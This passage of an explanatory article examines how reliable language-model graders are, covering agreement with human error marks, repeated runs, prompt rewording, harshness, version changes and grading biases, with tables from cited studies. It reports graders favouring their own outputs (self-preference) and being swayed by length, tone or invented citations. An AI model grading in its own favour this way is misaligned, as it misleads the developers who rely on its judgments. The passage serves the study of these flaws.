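Outside translation, researchers have used different tests, so their percentages are not comparable. The closest parallel is *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), which collected error marks on 496 one-line hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer texts. Two crowd workers checked each line for claims that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify.

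The workers barely agreed with each other. When any overlap counted as a match, F1 between the two sets of human marks was 0.34 for hotels with long source texts and 0.28 for those with short ones. When the error type also had to match, it fell to 0.20 and 0.11. The paper concludes that no model reached the human level, but its own figures show GPT-4o close to that level on the short texts. GPT-4o's F1 against the two sets of human marks there was 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.28 between the humans, although it reported roughly twice as many errors as they did.

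However, agreement with these annotators is weak evidence that a grader is accurate. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks, and when experts at the travel company reviewed a sample of 60 marks, they found no actual error in 32. These results show that the human annotations were unreliable, but not whether GPT-4o was any better.

When annotators are unreliable, researchers can insert known errors themselves. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 alter machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 paper-error pairs. These two models and others then each produced a ranked list of suspicious passages. GPT 5 did best, with the altered passage among its first three guesses in 19% of cases and among its first ten in 39%. The corresponding figures were 13% and 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 16% and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

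Planting errors in a published paper shows what the grader should have found, but not whether its other marks were false alarms, because the paper may already have contained mistakes. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that authors make. Even so, the low hit rate means that someone who reads the ten passages GPT 5 picks from each paper will miss most of the planted errors, each of which was serious enough to invalidate a main claim.

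Graders seem to do much better when they only have to explain what went wrong in an output already known to be faulty. For *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) collected 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, maths and answering questions about retrieved documents. They gave each model the task, the correct answer and the faulty output, and asked it for the most important issue. GPT-4o named the same issue as the human annotator in 66% of cases, Qwen-2.5-32B in 69% and the smallest Qwen model in 31%.

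These conditions made the task easier, because the model was told that there was an error, was given the right answer, and did not have to mark any words. In early trials, models reported problems in correct outputs, and GPT-4o tended to list three issues per output regardless of the output. Chirkova and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out correct outputs first, but this is seldom possible when a grader is in daily use.

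Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified whether two descriptions referred to the same issue. Comparing meanings was as awkward as comparing spans. In one example, the human wrote that the answer had stopped early because it reached the length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that the answer gave an incomplete overview. Claude labeled these a mismatch, though both statements were true and the first explains the second.

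A grader can report an error where the reference only follows a different convention. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML. The same model then listed the errors in its conversion and revised it, seven times in a row. In the reference files, a label such as a section name sits in an ordinary cell in the first column. The grader reported this as an error, and the revision turned the label into a heading across the full width of the table. Many web designers would prefer the heading, but it lowers the accuracy measured against the reference.

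An audit of the reported errors found that claims contradicting the reference were most common where accuracy had fallen furthest, while genuine errors were most common where it had improved. A language model labelled the reports and the author checked the labels, so the audit is only moderately strong evidence. It also doesn't prove that false error reports caused the losses, because on 99 tables average accuracy fell by almost the same amount when the model was told to improve its output without a list of errors. When a grader disagrees with an answer key, it helps to separate real mistakes from differences of convention, which a sentence in the prompt may fix.

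### Why the scores can agree when the marks do not

An MQM score depends on the number and severity of the errors a grader reports, not on their location. Suppose a person finds one major and two minor errors in the first paragraph of an answer, and a grader reports the same number of each in the third. Both deduct 7 points, so their scores match, but F1 is zero because none of the errors they marked overlap.

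That would be a coincidence for a single answer, but over many answers it becomes the normal pattern. Say a text contains $n$ real errors, and two annotators notice each of them independently with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. To keep it simple, assume that they never mark anything wrongly. On average their lists contain $nq_1$ and $nq_2$ errors, of which $nq_1q_2$ are on both, so that

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2\,nq_1q_2}{nq_1+nq_2} = \frac{2\,q_1q_2}{q_1+q_2}$$

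If two annotators independently notice half of the errors in a text, the F1 between their lists is 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 if they each notice a quarter. But a text with three times as many errors still loses, on average, three times as many points from either annotator. Over enough texts, the random differences average out, and the two annotators' scores rank translation systems almost identically.

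The WMT results fit this account. In one task, graders scored translations, and Lavie and colleagues checked whether they ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as people did, using a measure on which guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.85. AutoLQA, an entry from the team whose marks had matched human ones at only 9%, scored 0.71. For individual passages, where there is less to average, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.49 on a related measure. This was lower than the 0.55 scored by chrF, an old formula that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

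Scores can agree with human judgments even when the scoring method doesn't try to locate errors. In a separate test, Schmidtová and colleagues used 120 hotel descriptions from an earlier study, each with about twenty usable human verdicts on whether it contained an unsupported claim. A count of the words each description shared with its source text predicted the proportion of yes verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63.

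A good correlation with human scores is therefore no evidence that the listed errors are real.

### How much of the disagreement is human

Defenders of AI graders can reply that the test is unfair, because people who annotate the same text also list different errors. They are partly right, because if people notice only half of the errors, a flawless grader will seem to be wrong in half of its reports, and its F1 will be no higher than 0.67.

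Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested how much of the disagreement disappears when people take a second look. Professional translators annotated news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. Later they reviewed a finished list of errors, which they could change, shorten or extend. The list was their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's, and they did not know which. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of the errors originally on the list.

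| List under review | Chinese–English: deleted | Chinese–English: added | English–German: deleted | English–German: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 11 | 30 | 10 | 41 |
| A colleague's | 25 | 59 | 21 | 55 |
| An automatic system's | 29 | 174 | 25 | 202 |

Even when rechecking their own annotations, the translators added three to four times as many error marks as they removed. People who annotate a text only once therefore mainly go wrong by missing errors, so some of a grader's apparent false alarms must be correct.

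Reviewing also increased agreement between different annotators. Riley and colleagues compared error lists from separate groups of annotators, so that nobody could agree merely by copying the same starting list. After both groups had reviewed their lists, character F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. These gains are small, and most of the disagreement remained after careful review, which suggests that much of it concerns what counts as an error and where it begins and ends.

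Human inconsistency explains why the figures are low for everyone, but it doesn't so easily explain why graders usually score lower than the second human. As with the yes-or-no verdicts in the first section, a flawless grader would agree with each person better (0.67 here) than the two people agree with each other (0.5). A grader that scores lower than the second human must be missing errors, inventing them or following different conventions. Different conventions are a plausible cause, since two annotators with the same training share habits that a model has never learned. But habit can't explain the Arabic result, because the rule was in the prompt.

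Sometimes the human annotations are more likely to be wrong than the grader. The Apple study had two rounds of human MQM annotation for 70 language pairs. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the scores from the two rounds showed no agreement or negative agreement, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one round much better than with the other. This is a reason to check the other round first, though it doesn't prove that round was bad. The study also compared scores in 44 combinations of language pair and subject area from WMT's 2025 data. Gemini agreed with the annotators significantly better than they agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20.

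A fair check therefore needs at least two human annotations of the same outputs, so that the grader's F1 can be compared with a human F1 calculated under the same matching rule. It also helps to have someone review the reference annotations before the comparison, particularly for missed errors. Riley and colleagues found that this review can start from an AI grader's list of errors without taking longer. Translators who corrected such a list took 2–12% less time than those who worked without one, and their results agreed better with the reviewed human annotations in nearly every comparison.

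Reviewers may accept errors already on the list without checking them properly. To measure this, Riley and colleagues added false errors, each labelling a random word or two as a major mistake. On average, the translators left 13% of these untouched for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. Most individuals did better than average, but one English–German translator kept 79%. Adding a few false errors is an easy way to find such a reviewer before relying on the results.

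## Measuring repeatability, harshness and change between versions

Poor agreement with human annotators can have several causes. A grader's scores may vary at random, they may depend on an accidental choice of words in the prompt, or the grader may simply be stricter than people are. Developers can tell these causes apart in four steps:

1. Grade the same outputs several times without changing anything.
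2. Reword the prompt without changing its meaning, and grade the outputs again.
3. Compare the grades with people's on an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people have already graded.
4. Grade the anchor set again whenever the grader's version changes.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) is an audit that covers all four. Sunkavalli had 12 AI graders from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 student essays, three times each. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection. The paper is a single-author preprint on student essays, not model outputs, so its figures may not hold for chatbot answers. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards, although nobody independent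 confirmed the timing.

### Dividing the variance

When several graders score the same outputs several times, each score can be written as a sum:

$$x_{ijr} = \mu + q_i + h_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores and $q_i$ is how far output $i$ lies above or below it. The term $h_j$ is grader $j$'s general harshness or leniency, $c_{ij}$ is the grader's consistent reaction to output $i$, and $e_{ijr}$ is the random variation in run $r$.

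The spread among repeated runs gives the size of the random part, and the graders' overall averages show how much their harshness differs. If a grader's average for one essay is still unusual after allowing for harshness, the essay's quality and random error, the remainder is the grader's reaction to that essay. For the Portuguese essays, which have scores from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli's estimates were:

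| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essays | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Harshness of the graders | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Graders' reactions to topics | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Graders' reactions to essays | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

A developer who only checks whether one grader gives the same grades when rerun will see the 8% that comes from repeated runs but miss the 32% that depends on the choice of grader.

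### Repeating the same grading

Random variation looks much larger in some other studies. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45% of the variance was within questions, meaning it came from repeated scoring of the same answers.

The choice of answers probably explains most of the difference from the 8% in the audit. Yagubyan deliberately used good answers, which averaged 9.3 or 9.4, so their quality could hardly vary. The random variance was 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If answer quality had had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same random variance would have made up only $0.36/(4 + 0.36) \approx 8\%$ of the total. Repeatability is therefore better reported in points than as a share of variance. In Yagubyan's test, 0.6 points was still too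 much, because the two answers to a question differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on average.

Yagubyan also had the graders choose the better answer 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, but the instability was concentrated in a few questions. The median across questions was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, while 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20% with each grader. The order of the answers varied at random, so a preference for whichever answer comes first may have caused some of the changes. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 87% of cases, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%.

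In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found repeatability problems beyond close calls on two existing benchmarks. They ran three open models three times each. On SummaC, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, the models chose between two chatbots' conversations or declared a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Grader | With itself, SummaC | With itself, MT-Bench | With humans, MT-Bench |
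|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

No grader reached an alpha of 0.8, which is often used as the threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the MT-Bench conversations. But alpha between humans was also only 0.48, so Qwen3 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

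One remedy is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In Yagubyan's study, setting it to zero reduced the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation can remain because the provider's hardware does not always do the calculation in exactly the same way.

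Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off random sampling makes graders less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy on SummaC fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between single runs. Lowering the temperature also hardly affects harshness, which is a better reason for caution. In the audit, it changed each grader's average score by at most 9 points in 1,000.

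Grades can also be almost perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 GPT-2 answers three times each on a 100-point scale. LLaMA gave 97% of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen 92%. But LLaMA's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.28 and were on average 23.0 points too high, while Qwen's correlated at 0.34 and were 9.5 points too high. All three models are very weak by current standards, but the study does concern model outputs, and it shows that AI graders can be too lenient as well as too harsh.

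### Rewording the prompt

A grader that gives stable scores with one prompt may give different scores after a trivial edit to that prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with an original prompt and three edited versions. One version had typos in five words, one had three extra line breaks, and one had five words replaced with synonyms.

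Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of an output from the effect of the prompt. In their model, the probability that output $j$ gets a grade of at least $k$ with prompt version $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

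where $\theta_j$ is the output's estimated quality, the same for all four prompts. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of grade $k$ or better. A higher $\alpha_p$ means that the grade depends more sharply on quality.

They then measure how much $\theta$ varies among outputs that received the same grade, and compare this figure across the four prompts. Their measure of prompt consistency, $C_V$, is the standard deviation of the four figures divided by their average, and they accept values up to 0.10. They also require at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences between outputs.

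No model met both conditions on every criterion. On SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, GPT-4o passed for relevance, consistency and fluency but had a $C_V$ of 0.29 for coherence. GPT-4o-mini passed for relevance and coherence, but its $C_V$ was 0.92 for consistency and 0.60 for fluency. A prompt that works for one criterion may therefore not work for another.

In a follow-up test on chatbot dialogues, more detailed instructions usually helped, but also asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-4o's $C_V$ for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also had to reason first. With GPT-4o-mini, adding reasoning raised $C_V$ on all five criteria. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one increased the share of variance that reflected real differences from 57–87% to at least 90%, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent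 further gain.

$C_V$ cannot detect a uniform shift in grades. If a typing error lowered every grade by one point, the outputs would stay in the same groups and $C_V$ would be zero. Developers should therefore also compare the average grade under each wording.

Larger changes can alter the verdict. When Yagubyan rewrote the whole prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, though some of these close calls might have changed anyway. In the audit, rewording the Portuguese prompt left the graders in nearly the same order from lenient to harsh, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. Rewording the English prompt changed the order more, with a correlation of 0.56.

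### How far harshness can differ

The graders in Sunkavalli's audit differed greatly in harshness, though their scores followed the human scores about equally well. The table gives results for five of the twelve graders on the Portuguese essays.

| Grader | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
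| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The range from +30 to −189 is 219 points in 1,000, while all twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation but differ by 149 points.

The human scores for these essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows how many people marked each one. This makes it uncertain how harsh any grader is compared with a trained examiner, but it doesn't affect the differences between graders. ASAP offers a better comparison, because two trained people scored each essay. Their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, whereas the AI graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. This exaggerates the contrast, because it compares the extremes of 11 graders with the gap between two people. Measured by standard deviation, the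 AI graders' harshness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two people's.

Harshness can also depend on the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the AI graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because essays with very high human scores include some that the human overrated, so any second marker will tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli removed this effect on the ASAP essays by sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the AI grades with the other person's. The AI graders were still more lenient towards weak essays than strong ones in two of the four sets, but not in the third, and the pattern was reversed in the fourth.

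A grader's harshness also depends on the grading form. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores, some graders became much harsher and others more lenient on the same essays. A correction measured on one form may therefore be wrong for another.

To test whether such large differences in harshness change which grader agrees best with people, Sunkavalli removed each grader's average harshness and ranked the graders again by weighted kappa. The biggest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller reversals, so it doesn't prove that harshness never affects the ranking.

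### When averaging helps

In the audit, averaging repeated grades made them stable but not accurate. Even when Sunkavalli averaged three runs, the best AI grader beat a second trained human on only one of the four ASAP sets. This seems to contradict *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), in which averaging eight scores instead of using one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%.

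The two studies define accuracy differently. Sunkavalli measured how far each score was from the human score. Lail, who works at the company Composo AI, only checked whether the best of four answers got the highest score, and that result stays the same if every score is too high or too low by the same amount.

Suppose the pass mark is 500 and two essays deserve 600 and 560 points. A grader marks both 150 points too low on average. Its scores also vary with normally distributed random errors that have a standard deviation of 43 points, the figure for repeated runs in the audit.

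| | One grading | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in each score | 43 points | 15 points |
| Constant offset | −150 points | −150 points |
| Chance that the better essay scores higher | 74% | 97% |
| Chance that the better essay passes | 12% | under 1% |

Averaging makes the ranking much more reliable, but it also makes it almost certain that the better essay will fail. In the notation used earlier, the expected squared error of an average of $k$ scores is

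$$h^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

where $h$ is the grader's offset, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of its reactions to particular outputs, and $\sigma_e^2$ the random variance. More gradings shrink only the last term. When the task is to rank outputs, $h$ cancels out, but the reactions to particular outputs do not.

Lail's scoring rule also makes the gain look bigger. Scores were whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as an error. With one score per answer there were 353 ties in about 1,730 cases, and with eight there were 77. If every tie had been between the right answer and one rival, and a coin toss had decided it, accuracy would have risen only from about 82% to 84%. Some ties will have involved more answers or left out the right one, so the gain with coin tosses was probably larger than two points. Still, much of the reported improvement comes from separating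 answers that had the same whole-number score.

The gains also level off. Accuracy was 78.4% with three scores, 81.4% with seven and 81.5% with eight. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini chose the same answer in only 79% of cases even when each gave eight scores, so at least one of them must make mistakes that repetition doesn't remove.

For a developer who only needs rankings, averaging can be good value. The average of eight GPT-5.4 mini scores was right 79.2% of the time and cost 1.2 times as much as a single GPT-5.4 score. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters in that kind of task raised the accuracy of a single GPT-5.4 score from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no cost. Lail tested only the GPT-5.4 family, with its reasoning mode switched off.

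### Correcting harshness with an anchor set

A developer can correct a constant offset by finding the average difference between AI and human grades on an anchor set, then subtracting it from new grades. Sunkavalli tried this on Portuguese essays outside the anchor set. The root mean squared error, averaged over the graders, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line between AI and human scores reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matched the entire distribution of scores, did worse at 178, probably because 100 essays were too few for it.

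Most of the error remained, because subtracting a constant cannot correct grading errors that vary from essay to essay. The human scores also contain errors, which no correction of the AI grades can remove.

The effect on pass/fail verdicts was much larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correction with 100 anchor essays cut this share to 10%, but the share that passed when they should have failed rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of essays still got the wrong verdict. Sunkavalli added these tests after settling the original plan, so they are exploratory. They measure errors in individual verdicts, not in an estimated pass rate for a whole group.

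### Separate scores that influence each other

Each Portuguese essay gets five sub-scores, for skills such as grammar and argument. A grader that gives an essay a high score for argument may also give it too much credit for grammar, which psychologists call halo. Sub-scores would normally be correlated even without halo, since good writers tend to be good at several skills. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the variation explained by the essay's overall quality, the grader's harshness and the difficulty of each skill. The remaining correlation between sub-scores is the estimate of halo.

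Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether AI graders show more halo than trained people, because the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model and the essays. In the planned comparison, the estimates averaged 0.26 for AI graders and 0.15 for people, but the AI graders scored Portuguese essays and the people scored English essays with different sub-scores. When Sunkavalli had the AI graders score the same English essays on the same skills as the people, the AI graders had the lower estimates. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other, while the two people had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

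Grading each skill in a separate call reduced halo. In a test with six of the cheaper graders and 125 essays, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Separate calls can also make grades less accurate, as the RAND comparison described earlier showed, so they make most sense when somebody will use the individual sub-scores.

### When the version changes

A new version can be much harsher or more lenient than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Portuguese essays, and all five differences were too large to be due to chance.

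| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have lowered the recorded quality of the same essays by 133 points. Newer models were not consistently harsher or more accurate. Agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 but rose from 0.18 to 0.33 between the two Nova models.

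Agreement with people also changed clearly in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that it would stay the same while harshness changed, so that ordinary checks would miss the change in harshness. A developer can therefore treat a drop in agreement as a warning that something has changed, but can't tell from it how many points the scores have moved.

These models had different names, but a provider could also change a model without renaming it. Sunkavalli checked for this by regrading the same 12 essays during the study, and found no such change, but did discover that Sonnet 4 had become unavailable before the English essays were graded.

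The direct way to measure a shift is to grade the same anchor outputs with both versions, so that differences in quality between outputs cancel out. For $m$ outputs, the uncertainty of the average change is $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual changes. In the audit, $s$ ranged from 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the uncertainty is therefore at least 10 points, small enough to detect a 133-point shift but too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. In simulations, grading 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

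Developers can compare versions without new human grades, but they need human grades for the anchor set to correct the new version's offset. With 100 human-graded anchor essays, Sunkavalli's correction removed the false 133-point fall on average, and 95% of individual corrections were within 13 points. Developers should also store the old version's grades on the anchor set, because a provider may withdraw that version before they compare the two.

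## Finding errors that a grader makes every time

When a developer runs the grader on an anchor set several times, some outputs get the wrong grade in every run, even after a correction for constant harshness. The developer can predict where else the grader will fail by looking for what these outputs have in common. The likely causes are that the grader responds to surface features such as length, prefers its own outputs, lacks relevant knowledge, or never applies some of the criteria.

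The developer can tell these causes apart by changing one thing and grading again. For example, the developer could use the two replies from the first section, which explain why water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Mont Blanc. Reply A gives the wrong cause, cold air, and reply B gives the right one, lower air pressure.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What a faulty grader does |
|---|---|---|
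| Position | Swap the order of the replies | Picks whichever comes first |
| Length | Pad A with sentences that add nothing | Switches from B to A |
| Confident tone | Add "undoubtedly" to A | Switches from B to A |
| Cited authority | Add an invented book reference to A | Switches from B to A |
| Preference for own outputs | Replace the grader's own wrong reply with another model's equally wrong one | Picks the wrong reply only if it wrote it |
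| Missing knowledge | Put the correct explanation in the prompt | Picks A without it and B with it |
| Criterion never applied | Plant an error that breaks the criterion | Gives the same grade as before |

Some verdicts change from run to run even when the pairs stay the same, so the developer should also regrade the unaltered pairs. If 12 verdicts in 100 change after padding and 8 change in a plain rerun, padding probably accounts for only about 4 of the 12.

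### Position, length and style

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated many of these tests by having a language model make the changes. For example, the model lengthened an answer without adding information, or invented a plausible book as a source. They count a grader as robust if its verdict stays the same after the change, so a grader that picks the wrong answer both times passes.

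Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, avoid this by looking only at verdicts that were right before the change. Their test set, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of chatbot answers for which people had recorded a preference. To test each of seven features of style, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash weaken the feature in the better answer and add it to the worse one. Other tests swap the order of the answers, add a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse one, or add a statement of the writer's gender or race to the better one. They dropped rewritten pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human preference, which left 4,504 pairs across 12 kinds of bias.

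The table shows each grader's accuracy on the unaltered pairs and the percentage of its correct verdicts that became wrong. The last two graders are reward models, which give each answer a number without writing anything, so the order test doesn't apply to them.

| Grader | Accuracy before | Flipped, all tests | Flipped by length | Flipped by formatting | Flipped by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
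| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 83.0 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 83.1 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – |

The two reward models have almost the same accuracy on ordinary pairs, but the Llama model's correct verdicts flipped twice as often. The flip rates understate the difference between the models because the changes also turned some wrong verdicts into right ones. Skywork lost 288 correct verdicts and gained 243, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The Llama model lost 588 and gained 161, so its accuracy fell by 14 points. Claude's accuracy fell by about 2 points. A flip rate of about 10% may therefore be due less to bias than to other effects of the rewriting,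 and losses and gains need to be reported together.

The order test shows that an ordinary accuracy check can favor the worse grader if the better answer always comes first. Zhou and colleagues first showed the graders every pair in that order, and Qwen3-8B got 86% right, compared with 80% for Claude. When they swapped the answers, Qwen3-8B was still right on only 47% of all pairs and Claude on 72%.

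These graders are all well behind current models, so the sizes of the effects are out of date. Training can also reduce the effects. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a grader, its flip rate was 20.7% without altered pairs in the training data and 10.8% with them. But the training and the test covered the same kinds of bias, so this doesn't show that the grader would resist a kind that wasn't in its training data.

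### Preference for the grader's own outputs

A grader may score its own answers higher than a rival's because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted reference score from the score the grader gives its own answer. Suppose a grader gives its own answers an average of 8.2 and a rival's 7.4, while the reference scores are 8.0 and 7.5. The grader overrates itself by 0.2 and underrates the rival by 0.1, so its self-preference is 0.3 points, not the raw difference of 0.8. The comparison includes the rival because a grader that is lenient to everyone would also overrate itself.

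On hard questions, a grader may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem, in which case it might choose anyone's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability. Only the extra votes for the grader's own answer count as self-preference.

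Recent results conflict on whether self-preference survives such checks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had graders score selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the graders did not know who had made the selection. It returned when a selection was labeled as the grader's own, even falsely, and labeling a selection as another model's lowered its score.

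*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found self-preference in graders that were checking outputs against explicit criteria. The bias was strongest when the grader correctly recognised an output as its own. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio for recognised outputs was 1.88, where 1 means no self-preference. The two results are compatible if graders favour outputs they judge to be their own, whether they judge by a label or by the text. Removing model names from the prompt is easy and prevents the bias that comes from labels, but not the bias that comes from the text.

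### Questions that the grader cannot answer itself

Using a different model as the grader doesn't fully solve the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this is expected, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

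Kim and colleagues then marked models' answers using another model's answers as the key. Throughout, the scores were too high for models weaker than the one that produced the key and too low for stronger models. For example, suppose the key is right on 80 of 100 questions. A perfect model scores only 80, because its correct answers to the other 20 are marked wrong. A weaker model is right on 60 questions, including 55 that the key also has right. On the 20 questions that the key has wrong, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the key 9 times. It therefore scores 55 + 9 = 64, which is 4 more than it got right.

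A real grader also reads the argument, which might change its grade. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this by having nine graders mark 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

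The bias extended beyond related models. Goel and colleagues measured how similar each candidate's answers were to the grader's, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. With the candidate's accuracy held constant, similarity correlated with the grader's marks at between 0.35 and 0.65. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Both analyses used multiple-choice answers to measure similarity, so it is unclear how well the results apply to essays or translations, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

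A developer can test whether missing knowledge caused an error by giving the grader a reference answer. If the verdict becomes correct, missing knowledge was the cause, and supplying the reference also fixes the error. If the verdict stays wrong, the developer should check the reference for mistakes and then look for another cause.

### Criteria that the grader never applies

A grader can have the necessary knowledge and still ignore part of the scoring form. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) gives the clearest example. The study, done in Rwanda, used 524 questions of the kind that community health workers ask. Each had up to six answers, one from a Rwandan clinician and the others from language models. Other Rwandan clinicians scored the roughly 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria and discussed any scores that differed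 by more than a point. Five AI graders scored the same answers.

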